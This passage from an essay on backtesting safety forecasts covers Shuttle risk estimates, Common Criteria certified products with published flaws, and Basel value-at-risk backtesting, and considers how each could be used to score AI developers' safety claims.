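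Formal analyses also disagreed widely. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) cites an early analysis by Wiggins that put the risk at 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and another by Weatherwax that put it at 1 in 35. The table shows how well each figure fits the two losses, assuming every flight was equally risky.

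| Forecast for each flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of exactly two losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 0.001 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 (Wiggins, low) | 0.01 | 0.009% |
| 1 in 1,000 (Wiggins, high) | 0.14 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 1.4 | 24% |
| 1 in 35 (Weatherwax) | 3.9 | 16% |

The managers' figure was already untenable after Challenger, because it implied only a 1 in 4,000 chance of any loss in the first 25 flights. But two losses are too few to show whether 1 in 100 or 1 in 35 was the better forecast.

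The risk also varied between flights. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used NASA's latest risk model, which drew on 30 years of flights, to estimate the risk at earlier stages. The estimate for the first flight was about 1 in 12, so even the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 was about eight times too low at the start.

Hamlin found that the shuttle's risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It dropped by about 40% with the redesign after Challenger and by about 35% with the changes after Columbia. In between, it rose by about 80% when a workplace safety directive required NASA to stop using Freon to apply foam to the external fuel tank, and more debris began to hit the orbiter. A safety claim made before that change would have been out of date afterward, even though the spacecraft looked the same.

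If each flight had a 1 in 12 risk of failure, the chance of 24 successes in a row would be about 12%. So NASA's unbroken record before Challenger was fairly lucky, and much weaker evidence of safety than it must have seemed.

Hamlin's model includes what NASA learned from both accidents. A scorer can use its results as outcomes but shouldn't fault a forecaster in 1981 for not knowing them. Benjamin and colleagues therefore estimated what a thorough analysis could have found at the time. They took Hamlin's figures and replaced the two risks that the accidents had exposed, debris and the solid rocket motors, with their much lower modern values. Just before Challenger's last flight, the real risk was about five times what this analysis would have given, so even good analysts with all the available data would have missed most of the danger.

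Researchers found a similar gap for nuclear power. A 1975 study predicted one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation, but there have been three in about 15,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. The researchers judged that only the Fukushima accident came from a known kind of risk. Three accidents are too few to estimate the ratio precisely.

One proposal is to add a margin to calculated risks to allow for what analysts don't yet know. For a new technology built under significant time pressure, at an organisation that gives cost or schedule the same priority as safety, the margin is about four times the calculated risk, so the total is about five times. Most of the data behind this figure come from spaceflight, so there is no strong reason to expect the same number for AI. A scorer could easily test it by multiplying each developer's stated probability by five, registering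 the result as a rival forecast, and comparing their scores.

This requires developers to state probabilities, which NASA was slow to do. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) recall that the agency's early probability estimates were very pessimistic, and that it used such calculations much more after the Challenger accident.

### Certified products with published flaws

Flaws in security products are much easier to miss than the loss of a shuttle, even when an independent laboratory has examined the product. Under an international scheme called Common Criteria, the vendor of a firewall, smartcard or operating system chooses a set of security requirements, often from a standard template, and pays a laboratory to check that the product meets them. Higher assurance levels require more thorough evidence.

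In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) collected 5,356 certificates from the scheme's official website and wrote software to match them with the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public list of software flaws. They found 362 products with at least one known flaw and 3,114 different flaws in total. About 59% of the flaws became public after the product was certified.

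The other 41% were already public on that date. Some of these may not be mistakes, because vendors can patch a flaw without recording it in the public documents. But one vendor waited until three years after certification to fix three flaws that were already public when the product was certified. A backtest can use the flaws that were already public to test whether the laboratory checked what it could have known, and the later ones to test whether its examination could find something new.

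The share of certified products with flaws is hard to estimate. Dividing 362 by 5,356 gives 7%, but that assumes every product the software couldn't link to the database's product records is flawless. The software linked only 684 certificates, and 362 is 53% of those. This second figure is probably too high, because products often enter the records when somebody reports a flaw in them. Some of the links are also wrong. When the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand, 89% were correct.

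Janovsky and colleagues then tested whether products with stricter certification had fewer known flaws. The correlation between assurance level and number of known flaws was -0.02, indistinguishable from zero. The correlation was slightly stronger for some individual requirements, but never beyond about -0.08. Products at higher levels did have less severe flaws on average, with a correlation of -0.28.

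The near-zero result could mean that strict testing prevents few flaws. It could also mean that strictly tested products attract more scrutiny, because banks and governments use them and researchers gain recognition for breaking them. That scrutiny can make a safer product look worse, as it can with popular chatbots. Average severity is probably less affected, since more scrutiny tends to turn up minor flaws as well as serious ones.

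Janovsky and colleagues found only two distinct flaws in the whole smartcard category, affecting 23 certificates, and both were famous. The smartcard industry doesn't use the public database as its main way of reporting flaws, so the team left smartcards out of the rest of the analysis. Someone scoring products from the database without knowing this would have ranked smartcards among the safest in the scheme.

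One of the two flaws, called ROCA, was in a code library that the chipmaker Infineon used to generate encryption keys. It affected Estonia's national identity cards, among many others. The database entry named the library but at first listed only one type of chip and left out most of the affected smartcards. The software linked the flaw to 16 certificates and found another 119 that referred to those. A reference doesn't prove that a product is vulnerable, but a mistake in a shared component can undermine many certificates at once. AI products that run on the same model have the same weakness.

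A certificate can also stay formally correct because of what it assumes. The laboratory that examined one network camera assumed that attackers had "no chance" of connecting a malicious device to the local network. A break-in through that network would matter a great deal to the camera's owner but wouldn't contradict the certificate. The scorer needs to record such assumptions with the claim, and could reasonably keep a separate count of how often they turn out false.

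### How banks backtest value at risk

Banks have far more data because they make a new forecast every day. A bank's one-day value at risk, at the 99% level, is the loss it expects to exceed on only 1% of trading days. If the figure is $10 million and the bank loses $12 million the next day, supervisors call this an exception. In a year of 250 trading days, an accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average.

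Many banks already made this comparison, and called it backtesting, when the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) added it to international capital rules. The rules set the capital a bank had to hold against trading losses by multiplying its value at risk by at least three. The multiplier rose with the number of exceptions in the past year.

The Basel Committee sorted the results into three zones. The probabilities in the table follow from those in its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, which assume that each day's result is independent of the others.

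| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier (1996) | Chance if the true rate is 1% | Chance if it is 2% | Chance if it is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 0.5% |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 3.4 to 3.85 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 19.0% |
| Red | 10 or more | 4 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 80.5% |

A bank with five exceptions had to hold about 13% more capital, and one with ten had to hold a third more. In the yellow zone, the supervisor presumed the increase applied unless the bank could show that its model was sound. In the red zone, the increase was virtually automatic.

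The committee used three zones because no single cut-off works well. With a cut-off of five exceptions, about one accurate model in nine fails. Yet a model that produces twice as many exceptions as it should still passes 44% of the time. These errors occur even with 250 forecasts a year, far more than the 20 claims in the earlier example of a developer's record.

The original rules also distinguished a bad forecast from a change in what the bank owned. A bank forecasts its risk based on what it holds at the end of one day, then buys and sells during the next. The committee therefore urged banks to compare the forecast with both their actual profit or loss and what it would have been if their holdings had not changed.

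### What has changed since 1996

The count of exceptions doesn't reflect their size, so a loss just over the limit counts the same as one that ruins the bank. Under the current rules, set out in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, banks calculate capital from expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. Supervisors still backtest value at risk with the same zones, although yellow is now called amber. The multiplier now runs from 1.5 to 2 instead of 3 to 4, so the maximum penalty still raises it by a third.

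Each trading desk now has to pass its own backtest. A desk with more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level in a year, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, has to calculate its capital by a standard formula instead of the bank's model. This stops a bank from hiding one bad model among many good ones.

Banks also test whether the risk model leaves out anything important. For each trading desk, the bank compares the daily profits that its risk model and its accounting systems calculate for the same fixed holdings. A desk passes comfortably if the two series have a rank correlation above 0.80 and similar distributions, and fails if the correlation is below 0.70 or the distributions differ too much. OpenAI did something similar when it ran GPT-5.4 on that model's own real conversations to find out how much error came from the simulated environment.

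The current rules also require banks to make both comparisons from 1996 and use whichever gives more exceptions. If a bank can't produce a forecast or a result for a day, that day counts as an exception.

### What carries over to AI

| Record | Number of cases | Does the product stay the same? | Who reports failures? | Do attackers look for weaknesses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 222 approvals in ten years | Yes, but the patients vary | Manufacturers must report to the FDA | No |
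| Space Shuttle | 135 flights, 2 losses | No, NASA kept modifying it | Everyone could see a loss | No |
| Certified products | 5,356 certificates | Each certificate covers one version | Vendors and researchers, unevenly | Yes |
| Banks | About 250 days a year per bank | No, holdings change daily | Banks must document every exception | No, but markets shift |
| AI models | Few releases per developer, with many related claims | No, sometimes it changes within weeks | Developers, under narrow and mostly confidential duties | Yes, and they adapt |

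The drug study's design is the easiest to apply to AI. A scorer could take every model released in 2025 with a system card and sort later events into grades, such as withdrawal, urgent fix or new warning. Reporting each grade separately would avoid having to choose between 32% and 1.4%.

The long follow-up is harder to copy because developers often replace a model within months, so a flaw that takes four years to surface may never do so in that model. But a scorer can try later jailbreaks on an archived model, without a reconstruction like Hamlin's.

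A scorer could borrow certification's practice of tracing components. Developers would have to give every model version a unique name and disclose which products run on it. Janovsky and colleagues ask certifiers for something very similar because they spent so much effort matching certificates to products.

The banking test suits claims about common kinds of misbehaviour. Each day, a developer could publish a limit that the rate of flagged replies should exceed on only 1% of days, and an auditor could count the exceptions (days over the limit) in a 250-day period. The days wouldn't be independent, since a popular jailbreak could push the rate over the limit for two weeks in a row. Market upheavals can cause the same problem in banking, so the Basel rules of 1996 let supervisors respond differently when many exceptions had one cause.

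The test would be useless for catastrophes. If a developer claims that the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000 and it is really 1 in 100, there is still a 99% chance that no catastrophe will happen that year to contradict the claim. The margins that Benjamin and colleagues propose are cruder, but they can be applied to events that have never happened.

The rule that missing data counts as failure would be worth copying unchanged. OpenAI never properly scored its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed its simulation. If unscored forecasts counted as failed, developers would have a good reason to keep the old simulation running. An auditor could also usefully make both of the banks' comparisons, scoring a claim against the model as released and against the live service with its later patches, and count the worse result.

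The capital penalty is harder to apply to AI developers. Penalising only underestimates would normally encourage forecasters to overstate risk, but a bank that overstates its value at risk has to hold more capital every day. An AI developer faces no similar ongoing constraint unless a regulator ties the forecast to a burdensome requirement, such as extra monitoring or a delayed release.

The greatest difference between AI and most of these fields is that people try to break AI safeguards, and they can read the system card and share what works. A failure rate from last year's models may therefore be a poor guide to this year's. A drug's side effects, by contrast, don't depend on what its label says. Of the four fields, only security certification has the same problem with attackers, and it has the least complete record of failures.
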